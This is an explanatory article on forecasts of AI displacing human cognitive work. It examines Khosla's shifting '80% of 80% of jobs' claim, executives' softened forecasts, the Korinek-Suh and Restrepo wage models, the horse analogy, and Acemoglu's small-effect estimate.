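# How much human cognitive work AI will displace: the 80/20 claim and the evidence on automation shares

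## What the 80/20 claim says, and what "share of work" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, draft documents and answer customers' questions, and economists, investors and company executives disagree about how much of people's paid work these systems will take over. They mostly argue about cognitive work, meaning work in management, professional, sales and office occupations. Economists call it displacement when people lose work because a machine does tasks that employers used to pay them for. Some people expect AI to make most human cognitive labour obsolete, while others expect it to displace only a small share any time soon. A third group thinks the share matters less than the tasks AI leaves to people, which may become the valuable ones.

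Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI and so has a stake in being right, predicts that AI will be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. His is the best-known of the forecasts that express AI's effect on work as a single fraction. The name "80/20 claim" covers any prediction that AI will do about 80% of work and leave about 20% to people. It is hard to say exactly what the 80% is a percentage of, and Khosla's own answer has changed several times.

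### Jobs, tasks and cognitive work

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse's tasks include drawing blood, triaging patients, charting vital signs, ordering supplies, and bathing people who can't wash themselves. The US Department of Labor lists the tasks for each occupation in a database called O\*NET. Most published estimates of AI's reach start from these lists. Researchers rate each task for whether AI could help with it, then add up the ratings.

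Anthropic goes through the nurse's job in this way in *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026). AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions or plan the shift's care schedule. Economists call this augmentation, meaning that a person does the work with AI's help. AI may also chart vital signs or order supplies without her, which is automation. And it may create new work for her, such as reviewing a care plan that an AI proposed. The tasks in a nurse's job have never been fixed. Hardly any nurse still writes paper charts by hand, and thirty years ago no nurse monitored patients remotely.

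Charting vital signs is one task on the list, but nurses do it many times a day, and each time is a task instance. If AI did the charting on one ward while nurses everywhere else still did it themselves, the task could count as one that AI does even though nurses still performed nearly all its instances.

Occupation counts give a rough measure of how much US work is cognitive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 163.5 million people at work in 2025, including the self-employed. About 71.3 million were in management, professional and related occupations and 30.6 million in sales and office occupations, together 62.4%. The share was 63.3% in October 2026. The measure is rough because it classifies whole occupations. Nurses are in the professional group, so all their hours count as cognitive, including time spent bathing patients, while a warehouse worker's paperwork isn't counted.

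### Khosla's figure from 2012 to 2026

Khosla was using the number 80 about doctors more than a decade ago. In January 2012, he wrote in *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* that patients would eventually not need the average doctor for 90–99% of their medical needs, though they would still need the top 10 or 20% of doctors for at least two decades. That is a claim about people, in which most doctors are replaced and the best ones stay. Davis Liu (2012), a primary care doctor who heard Khosla speak that summer, took his message to be that machines could replace 80% of doctors.

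By December, Khosla was applying the 80% figure to doctors' *tasks*, which he predicted computers would take over in *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*. He expected fewer doctors to be needed but gave no figure for that, and he thought the remaining ones would have more time to talk to patients. Lev-Ram (2013), in *Vinod Khosla bets big on big data*, nonetheless recalled the prediction as the replacement of 80% of doctors.

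Khosla made the general version of the claim in his 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, where he estimates that AI can do "80% of 80% of all jobs, maybe more", and names doctors, salespeople, structural engineers, chip designers, farm workers and assembly line workers. The phrase is ambiguous on its own, but he later specifies "80% of the work in 80% of jobs". His own summary of the essay adds a time frame of the next 25 years. Royle (2024), in *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*, quoted the estimate accurately but opened by calling it a prediction that AI will replace most jobs.

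Khosla's prediction changed in both scope and date in 2025. *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs* (Lutz, 2025) quotes him from a podcast as saying that within five years AI will be able to do 80% of "any economically valuable job humans can do". After an ellipsis, the quotation continues, "80% of all jobs can be done by an AI", which is a separate claim. The quotation deserves some caution because Fortune used generative AI for the article's first draft.

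Then in March 2026 Khosla told an interviewer that from about 2030 AI would be capable of doing "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs", according to the transcript in Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026). He did not explain how 80% became two-thirds. He may have multiplied 80% by 80%, which gives 64%, close to two-thirds, but that would be a share of *work*, and he was talking about a share of *jobs*.

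| Year | What AI will be able to do | Share of all work implied | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80% of the work in 80% of jobs | at least 64% | within 25 years |
| 2025 | 80% of any economically valuable job | 80% | within five years |
| 2025 | 80% of all jobs | at least 80% | within five years |
| 2026 | "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds" | at least 67% or 80% | from about 2030 |

These wordings have different implications for the nurse. Under the 2024 wording, her job may be in the fifth that AI leaves untouched, and if it isn't, she keeps a fifth of her work. Under the first 2025 wording, she keeps a fifth of her work whatever her job is. Under the 2026 wording, AI either can or can't do her whole job, and that wording implies nothing about individual tasks. The deadline has also moved up from about 2049 to about 2030.

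### What 80% of 80% adds up to

Only the 2024 wording requires multiplying the two shares, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so AI could do 64% of all work. This treats every job as the same amount of work. It also assumes that AI does nothing in the other fifth of jobs, so 64% is a minimum. If AI did a fraction *x* of the work in those jobs, the total would be 0.64 + 0.2*x*, or 70% when *x* is 0.3.

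The 64% floor is high. Cognitive occupations hold 62.4% of American jobs, so AI could do all the work in them and still fall short. Under the claim, AI does only 80% of the work in each job. Doing that in every cognitive job would cover 0.8 × 0.624, or about half of all work, and the other 14 points would have to come from other occupations.

Eighty per cent of 163.5 million jobs is 130.8 million, and cognitive occupations supply at most 101.9 million of those. At least 28.9 million must therefore be jobs such as cooking, cleaning, building, driving and farm work. That is 47% of all jobs outside cognitive work, and AI would have to do four-fifths of the work in each of them. Software alone won't do that, so the 2024 claim depends on robots, including self-driving vehicles. Khosla acknowledges this in the essay and predicts a million two-legged robots at work in ten years and perhaps a billion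 in 25. In countries where office workers make up a smaller share of the workforce than in the US, robots would have to do even more of the work.

People often quote the claim as if it were about office work. If AI did 80% of the work in 80% of *cognitive* jobs only, it would do 0.64 × 0.624, or about 40%, of all US work. That is as much work as 65 million people do, which would still be an enormous change, but it is half the headline number.

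### The Pareto principle and other ratios

The label "80/20" recalls the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that about 80% of effects come from about 20% of causes. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto observed around the turn of the twentieth century that roughly a fifth of the population owned roughly four-fifths of the land, and the management consultant Joseph Juran later extended the idea to things like factory defects. The principle describes how unevenly one quantity (land) is spread over another (owners). The two numbers measure different things, so they need not add up to 100; 5% of owners could hold 90% of the land. In the 80/20 claim, both numbers are shares of the same total, work, so they must add up to 100. The principle does not support the claim, because the uneven distribution of land or anything else is not evidence of how much work machines will take over.

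A single percentage is harder to interpret when a few tasks take up most of a worker's hours. Suppose a nurse has twenty tasks and four of them fill 80% of her hours. AI that took over the other sixteen would do 80% of her tasks but save her 20% of her time, and AI that took over the four would reverse those figures. Both percentages are a "share of work", and a share weighted by wages could be different again.

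SlashGear's *What Is The 30% Rule For AI?* describes a rule by which AI handles 70% of a workflow and people keep the 30% that requires creativity and critical thinking. The rule's origins are hard to trace, and it is advice about dividing up work, not a forecast. Kai-Fu Lee, formerly Google's president in China, predicted in 2019 that AI could displace about 40% of the world's jobs within 15 years. He now considers that figure much too low, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*. The 80%, 70% and 40% figures aren't comparable, because Khosla's is about what AI could do, SlashGear's is about how to divide up work, and Lee's is about jobs lost.

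### Four questions in one percentage

A figure like "80% of work" might describe any of four things: how much work AI *could* do, how much people actually give it, whether it replaces or assists the worker, and how many workers end up without a job. Anthropic surveyed 10,980 Americans in August 2026 and asked separately about AI's capabilities, its adoption, how much it does by itself, how much it raises productivity, and how long people take to find a new job.

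The answers can differ greatly. For example, a hospital with 100 nurses who each work 40 hours a week has 4,000 nursing hours a week. The numbers that follow are invented, and only the way they shrink matters.

If AI could handle or speed up tasks that fill half of those hours (charting, ordering, discharge instructions, scheduling, and remote monitoring), the share would be 50%. Khosla's 2026 wording gives this kind of number, which can be misreported as job losses. Despite its title, *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish* (Munis, 2026) reports in its text only his prediction that 80% of jobs will be "AI-capable" by 2030 and open to potential displacement.

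Now suppose the hospital uses AI for 40% of the instances of those tasks. The total falls to 800 hours, or 20%. Cost, habit, old software and the law can all keep this number down for years after the capability exists. Khosla acknowledges in his essay that not every society will allow AI to do what it can do. Munis mentions a New York bill that would ban AI from giving medical or legal advice.

Suppose AI does the task outright in half of those 800 hours, so the automated share is 400 hours, or 10%. In the other half, a nurse works with AI's help and needs only half the time, which saves another 200 hours and brings the total saved to 600. But somebody has to check the AI's triage and review its care plans. If these new tasks take 280 hours, the net saving is 320 hours, or the working week of eight nurses.

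The hospital could dismiss eight of its 100 nurses, let eight leave over the years without replacing them, or cut everyone's week by about three hours. If it took in 9% more patients, it would need all 100 again. For the same hospital in the same week, 50%, 20%, 10%, 8% and zero are therefore all arithmetically correct answers to the question "How much of nursing will AI take over?"

Khosla's 20% is ambiguous in the same way. In the essay he pictures it as a one-day working week, with everyone doing a little of the work that people still need or want to do. But it would also fit a very different labour market, in which one worker in five keeps a full-time job and the other four have none.

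How many people a service needs also depends on how much more of it customers buy when its price falls, and Khosla has given conflicting answers on this. In the essay he thinks the roughly $300 billion that the US spends on doctors' pay will likely stay the same while the number of services rises tenfold. In the summary he says a 90% fall in medical costs is unlikely to lead people to consume ten times as much care. Automation in one occupation can also affect others. In his December 2012 article Khosla cited a company's study in which software could safely send 75% of cases to registered nurses and the rest to doctors. If hospitals worked that way, automating the doctor's diagnosis would mean more work for nurses.

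## The case that most cognitive labour will become obsolete

Khosla has changed his percentage several times, but his reason for it has stayed the same. Engines let people use coal and oil in place of muscle power, and he thinks AI similarly multiplies the power of the brain. He therefore sees it as different in kind from the microprocessor, the internet and the mobile phone, which were tools for the brain to use.

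### Why AI might differ from earlier machines

A power loom only weaves cloth, so when looms replaced weavers, the weavers (or their children) could move to other jobs, many of which hadn't existed before. Economists call this newly created work "new tasks", and it is a large part of their explanation for why most people still have jobs after two centuries of machinery.

People who expect AI to make most cognitive labour obsolete think workers will find it harder to escape automation by moving to new tasks. They argue that AI copies the general ability to learn and reason, so it can learn the new tasks too. If a firm hands its bookkeeping to AI and then needs somebody to audit the books, the audit creates a job for a person only if a second AI can't do it. AI is also getting better and cheaper, so a worker who still does a task better or more cheaply than AI can't count on doing so next year.

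In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall the psychologist Daniel Kahneman telling a 2017 economics conference that the brain is a computer made of meat and "there is no magic there". If thinking is a physical process, other physical systems should be able to do it. This is a good argument that AI could eventually copy general human ability, but it doesn't establish when that will happen or how much it will cost, and employers don't replace people with machines that cost more.

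In his essay, Khosla expects AI to displace workers over 10 to 25 years, whereas the move out of agriculture took three generations. He writes that most American jobs were in agriculture in 1900 and only 4% were by 1970, though the Department of Agriculture's figure for 1900 is 41%. He predicts that AI tools will first let fewer designers and engineers do the same work, and that AI will then do the work without them. He doubts that retraining will help much, because AI may surpass people in whatever they retrain for.

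He also predicts that new kinds of jobs will appear, as film producing did after the camera, which fits poorly with the rest of his argument. But several of his examples, such as professional snowboarding and crafts sold on Etsy, are work that customers pay for partly because a person did it. Such work offers displaced workers far fewer alternatives than the weavers had.

### The forecasts, and how they softened

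Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. His claim is narrower than Khosla's because it covers only junior office jobs, but bolder because Amodei was forecasting job losses, while Khosla was mostly forecasting what AI could do. Media coverage tends to omit the "entry-level" qualifier. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026), for example, includes it in the summary but not in the headline.

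Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers, within 12 to 18 months. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027. Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* that Suleyman was backing away from the forecast by June.

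The founders of Mechanize go further than any of them. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett started the company in 2025 with the stated aim of automating all work, and it builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies can train their models. They didn't expect the fastest progress, though. In a podcast interview that April, Erdil guessed that AI able to fully replace a remote worker was about twenty years away.

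All of these people have money at stake, and forecasts of mass automation advertise what they sell or have invested in. Anthropic and Microsoft sell AI to employers, Khosla owns shares in OpenAI, and Mechanize sells to the companies that train the models.

In 2026 the commercial incentive began to reverse, as did some of the forecasts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted severe disruption to jobs, but in May he said that AI would not bring a "jobs apocalypse" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, 2026). His reaction is the title of Schwartz (2026), *I'm delighted to be wrong about this*. According to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Altman said the industry was roughly right about the technology and badly wrong about its social and economic effects.

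The same report quotes David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, who suspects two motives. The executives may have noticed that the labour market wasn't collapsing when they had predicted, and realised that it is bad business to say your product will wreck the economy. In surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to bring large layoffs also fell, from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026.

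Amodei softened his position less than Altman did. He now stresses that a firm can use AI to do more with the same staff, but in a June 2026 essay he wrote that large and lasting job losses may be inherent in a technology that reproduces human thinking so broadly. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, lists his proposed remedies, including wage insurance, tax credits for firms that keep their workers, and a universal basic income if demand for human work falls permanently.

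In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. This can't yet refute Amodei's prediction, because its five years run until May 2030, but Lichtenberg (2026) treats it as a refutation in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

Altman withdrew his forecast about jobs but kept his view of the technology. His change of mind therefore doesn't challenge the argument's first premise, but it casts doubt on the step from what AI can do to what happens to workers, which economists have examined in some detail.

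### Korinek and Suh: wages when machines can do everything

The economists mostly assume that AI will match people. Agrawal and colleagues told the contributors to their September 2025 conference to assume that AI as capable as the leading companies promise would arrive, and to work out the consequences. The economists' theory can therefore show what would happen to pay if AI matched people, but not that it will.

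*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) starts by dividing work into very small pieces. The O\*NET database lists "teach theories of economics" as one task, but that task contains dozens of smaller ones, such as recalling a theory, making slides and reading students' faces. These pieces differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing gets cheaper and AI improves, machines can do increasingly complex pieces.

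If new jobs only combine old tasks in new ways, a machine that can do all the old tasks can do the new jobs as well. Prompt engineering, for example, combines stating what you want, reading a draft and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots.

What happens to wages along the way depends on scarcity. Let Φ (phi) be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (machines, including computers) and *L* the number of workers. The machines spread out over the automated tasks, with *K*/Φ on each, and the workers crowd into the rest, with *L*/(1 − Φ) on each. Workers earn more than machines as long as there are fewer of them per task, which is true while

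Φ < *K* / (*K* + *L*).

Automation pushes wages in both directions. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also squeezes workers into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of each worker's labour. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second is stronger later. How sharply wages switch from rising to falling depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, meaning how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh assume it is below 1, so scarce tasks limit output.

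In one of their examples there are ten units of capital per worker and the elasticity is 0.2. Putting different values of Φ into their formulas gives the following, with output and wages measured against an economy in which machines do nothing:

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share (workers' part of income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
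| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% and above | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this example, wages are close to their peak at 80% automation but three-quarters below it at 90%. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, but they show that "AI will do 80% of the work" is compatible with both a boom in wages and a crash soon afterwards. With equal amounts of capital and labour, the same formula puts the threshold at 50%.

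The long-run outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is none, machines never automate every task, and wages can rise forever provided that enough hard tasks remain. Korinek and Suh also consider the case where there is a limit, on the grounds that a brain can do only so much computation. Machines then automate the last task at some definite date, and wages drop that day to what a machine earns for the same work, however much people have saved and invested.

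Saving does matter before then. Automation makes investment more profitable, and the new machines raise wages by making the remaining human tasks scarcer. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation and simulate four versions, each starting with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income.

- In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep pace.
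- In the baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can, machines finish the job in 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before full automation. Output ends up growing by 18% a year.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario the job takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In the "bout of automation", AI takes a large block of tasks quickly and a long tail of difficult ones stays with people. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

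The 20-year and 5-year timelines come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so they carry little weight. The size of the fall depends on the model's starting values, which put the final wage 64% below the initial one in the two AGI scenarios. The last scenario is the closest to what Amodei and Suleyman described, because Korinek and Suh use it to represent AI that automates cognitive jobs rapidly and other work later. Workers in that scenario recover, but only after nine years.

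The simplified main model has one kind of worker, who can do any task that machines can't and can move freely between tasks. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more while machines devalue everyone else's labour. Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, worsens the outlook for workers, whose labour stops being scarce even if hard tasks never run out. The outlook improves if AI also speeds up research, because better technology raises the wage at which workers and machines become interchangeable.

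### Restrepo: paid work that nobody would miss

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the economy long after AGI arrives. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, AGI means that every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of computing power (compute). This includes physical tasks, done by machines under AI control, and social tasks. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

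He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so output can't keep rising unless this work expands too or becomes enormously valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. An economy can keep supplementary work at a fixed level while everything else grows. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support, judges and, with some humour, academic economists as examples.

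Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would stay roughly fixed while compute multiplied everything else, and energy would become so expensive that it would be worth using compute to produce it. People may still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and they may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work.

Output then becomes a simple sum. In the case where all work is a bottleneck,

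*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, compute and people multiply each other's value. Afterwards a worker simply adds to the pile, like one more computer.

A worker's wage settles at the value of the compute that would replace her. If doing an accountant's work for a year takes compute that could otherwise produce $60,000 of output, the accountant earns $60,000, however rich the economy becomes. A worker in supplementary work that hasn't been automated earns less than her replacement would cost, because if she earned more, automating her job would be profitable.

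Labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *H* is the compute needed to replace every worker and *Q* is the compute in the economy. If *H* is 100 units, workers get half of all income when *Q* is 100 units and 1% when *Q* is 9,900, even if nobody's wage changes. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹ operations a second and might one day reach 10⁵⁴. He concludes that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed", since on those numbers the labour share goes practically to zero while everyone is still at work.

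He also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI and work as they did before. They would produce as much as they used to, so the AI economy must be paying them at least that much. Otherwise, moving them would raise total output.

The two results are consistent because they use different starting points. Restrepo compares wages at full automation with wages in an economy that has no compute. In the table above, wages at full automation are also no lower than they were with no machines, but they fall sharply from the peak in between. Restrepo's guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a pay cut for today's workers if automation has already raised their wages above the no-machine level. The guarantee also doesn't cover each worker separately, and it can fail if land or energy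 is scarce, because the no-AI zone would have to compete for them.

The effect on workers during the transition also depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful but good algorithms are missing, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. Workers who have no other task left then see their wages drop abruptly to the price of the compute that can do their work.

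Restrepo raises the "intriguing possibility" that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, which Fortune (2026) reported as his view. Even if machines left those jobs alone, the cost of a machine would still cap the pay of the people doing them.

### Horses, tractors and the price of a substitute

The arguments in both papers depend on AI being able to replace people in practically everything, at a competitive price. Horses are the standard example of workers that faced such a substitute. The economist Wassily Leontief drew the comparison in 1966, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* makes it carefully.

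For a long time new technology increased the demand for horses. A horse can pull about fifty times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, but canals carried so much more freight that England still needed its horses. Railways did destroy some horse jobs. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 there was one. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In 1900, the evidence would have supported the claim that machines always create more work for horses.

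The internal combustion engine then arrived, and it could do nearly everything a horse did. By 1960 the US horse population was 85% below its peak. The change was slow, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

Comparative advantage guarantees that weaker workers have something useful to do, but not that the pay covers their food. Economists often reply that it protects these workers, since even someone who is worse at everything is least bad at something. The horse essay shows why that protection can fail. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. Letting it plough one acre frees the tractor to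 haul 10 more ton-miles. But if that extra haulage earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

The economist Brian Albrecht gives the critics' reply in *You are not a horse* (2026), published in his newsletter, Economic Forces. He agrees that if AI were a perfect substitute for people, any cost advantage would obviously lead to an all-AI economy, but he thinks the argument depends entirely on that assumption. For human labour to become obsolete as horses did, no dollar that anyone spends could pay for human work at any point in the supply chain, including cleaning the building. When AI makes something cheaper, customers have money left over, and they spend it on something else.

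So far that money has tended to go to people. About two-thirds of American consumer spending now goes to services, up from less than half in 1929, and service industries pay more of their revenue to workers than goods producers do. Albrecht cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts and changes in relative prices explain the rest. If that is right, people buy more services mainly because their incomes have risen, and AI would raise incomes further.

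Albrecht also calculates a floor for labour's share of income. If AI took 85% of the economy, and human labour made up at least 30% of the value of the remaining 15%, workers would get at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of all income. That is more than nine-tenths below the 66% that Korinek and Suh start from, and the economy would have to grow almost fifteenfold for workers' total pay to hold steady. Albrecht's numbers are a worst case that he doesn't expect. But someone who believes the 80/20 claim could accept a floor this low, since Khosla never said that the labour share would reach zero.

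The most serious objection to Albrecht's optimism comes from Philip Trammell, who argues that AI will keep inventing new products that compete with human-made ones for the same money. Original Coca-Cola's share of the American soft drink market fell from half to less than a fifth because people now have so many other drinks to choose from. Albrecht answers that this would have to happen to every human-intensive product at once. That is a fair description of what it would take for human work to vanish, but a large fall in demand for it would require much less.

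For the next few years, the obsolescence argument is weaker on price than on capability. Korinek and Suh consider a case in which AI suddenly becomes able to do a block of tasks before anyone has built the computers to run it. At first people still do all of those tasks. Wages then fall as computers arrive, and start to rise again once machines do the whole block and every worker has moved to other tasks. So an AI that can do a lawyer's work will displace lawyers only if there are enough chips to run it for less than the lawyers cost.

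### What people may not want machines to do

Unlike horses, people are customers and voters as well as workers, and they may want a person to do some things even when a machine would do them better. The economist Daniel Susskind has tried to work out how much paid work this would leave if machines outperformed people at everything, and he finds three limits on automation.

Comparative advantage is one limit, though he notes that it may leave people with work that pays too little to live on. Another is taste. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, yet chess is more popular than it has been for decades, because spectators want to watch people push themselves. Buyers pay extra for hand-tailored suits. A dying patient may want the company of someone who can *feel* her fear, which a machine could at most recognise. The last limit is moral, since many people think a human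 should pass a prison sentence or decide to fire a weapon, however well a machine might do it.

Susskind doesn't think any of these is secure. Tastes change, and few people would insist on a human doctor at any cost to their health. Moral objections hold firm only for people who don't care about results at all, and a machine that made much fairer decisions than human judges would test that indifference. Restrepo is more sceptical still. He asks who would insist on a human therapist if the alternative matched a team of the world's best, was available at any hour and never tired. He thinks enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, and that the real obstacle is its cost.

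These limits would protect some cognitive jobs better than others. At least one of them plausibly applies to judges, therapists and teachers, but none applies to someone who reconciles invoices, because customers care only that the invoices are right. The same is true of much other office work.

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. They also calculate how much output would be lost if a government adopted this as a policy. In their 20-year scenario, a government that wants the fastest wage growth lets automation run freely for 14 years and then slows it down, so wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but it grows until the economy forgoes almost everything it could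 have produced.

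## The case that only a small share will be displaced soon

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to have only a small effect on the American economy within about ten years. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates that AI will affect about 4.6% of the country's work and raise productivity by at most 0.66% over the whole decade, or about 0.06% a year.

### Acemoglu's calculation

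Acemoglu gets both figures by multiplying percentages, most of which he took from other researchers.

1. AI could take over or speed up about 20% of American work. Acemoglu derived this from an existing set of ratings of each task's exposure to AI, counting each occupation in proportion to its share of total wages.
2. Using AI would be profitable in 23% of that exposed work, and in the rest it would cost more than it saved. This gives 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all work.
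3. Where firms do use AI, they save 27% of their labour costs. This is the average result of two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that professionals finished writing tasks in 40% less time with ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer service staff handle about 14% more enquiries an hour.
4. Labour is only a little over half the cost of these tasks, and AI doesn't reduce the rest. The total cost of the tasks therefore falls by 14.4%.

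Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Of every $1,000 the economy spends, $46 goes to tasks that AI affects, and AI saves $6.60 of that. Acemoglu's first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71%, so some economists cite his estimate as 0.07% a year.

Acemoglu's 4.6% includes work that people still do with AI's help, and he doesn't separate this from work that AI displaces. The figure is therefore not a forecast of displacement, but it can be used to estimate an upper limit. If AI saves 27% of the labour in 4.6% of work, it saves about 1.2% of all labour, roughly the work of two million of America's 163.5 million workers. Displacement would reach that level only if employers cut an hour of paid work for every hour saved.

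Comparing Acemoglu's 4.6% with Khosla's 64% exaggerates their disagreement. Khosla's number is about what AI will be *able* to do, so the closest equivalent in Acemoglu's calculation is the 20% in the first step.

Acemoglu's estimate of the ten-year gain rises to about 0.9% if he adds a third experiment, in which programmers worked much faster with AI, or if he assumes that computer chips get cheaper. He thinks the true gain is probably below 0.66%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right answer depends on context and there is no objective measure of success. He guesses that at most 73% of the exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves only a quarter as much on the rest, which cuts the gain to 0.53%.

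Workers would see little of this gain. Acemoglu expects no sizeable rise in wages, a wider gap between capital and labour income, and probably lower real earnings for women with little education.

### Hulten's theorem

The final multiplication may look too simple, since a cheaper task can change how a firm organises everything around it. Acemoglu can ignore this because of a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Hulten's theorem is about total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. In Acemoglu's version,

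gain in TFP ≈ *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + *s*₃*c*₃ + …

where *s* is a task's share of the economy and *c* is the proportion by which AI cuts its cost.

If a hospital spends 5% of its budget on charting and AI makes charting 20% cheaper, the hospital saves 1% of its budget and can treat about 1% more patients. It might also rearrange its work, perhaps by having nurses chart more often. But if the hospital was already spending its money well, the last dollar it spent on charting was worth about as much as the last dollar it spent on anything else, so moving a few dollars between them gains almost nothing. The total gain therefore depends almost entirely on charting's share of the budget and how much cheaper charting gets.

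That reasoning requires markets to work reasonably well and the change to be small. The approximation is accurate for Acemoglu's inputs but far off for Khosla's. If AI cut the cost of 64% of all work by 80%, the formula would give a gain of about 51%. The exact gain would be about 105% if tasks can't substitute for one another at all, and about 180% if the elasticity of substitution across tasks is 1. So the theorem can give a reliable estimate for the economy when the effect on tasks is small, but it can't show that the effect will be small.

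Acemoglu also left out AI's effect on science, because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) include it in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and find that it raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in a scenario where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The physical parts of research slow the rest down. They add that this is probably an underestimate, since their model omits some of the ways AI research can speed itself up.

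Acemoglu's main estimate also excludes new tasks. He thinks they could raise productivity more than automation does, but that some would be harmful, such as designing addictive apps or defending against AI-powered cyberattacks. In a calculation he calls very speculative, AI raises GDP by 2% while leaving people 0.72% worse off.

### Where the 23% comes from

The second step cuts the affected share of work by more than three-quarters. It rests on *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The study examined when it would be cheaper for a firm to build a vision system than to keep paying people to do the same visual tasks.

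The researchers found 420 tasks in the O\*NET database that a vision system could do, such as inspecting products for defects. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated the cost of building a system that accurate. They put the engineering at $1,765,000 upfront and $242,840 a year for maintenance, and added the cost of data and computing over the system's five-year life.

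"Beyond AI Exposure" uses a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, to show why automating a task with computer vision often isn't worthwhile. Checking that ingredients haven't gone off is about 6% of a baker's work, so a perfect vision system would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. That is less than a tenth of what the system would cost to maintain.

Vision tasks account for 1.6% of workers' pay in American businesses outside farming. Automating them would be profitable for 23% of that pay, or 0.4% of all pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

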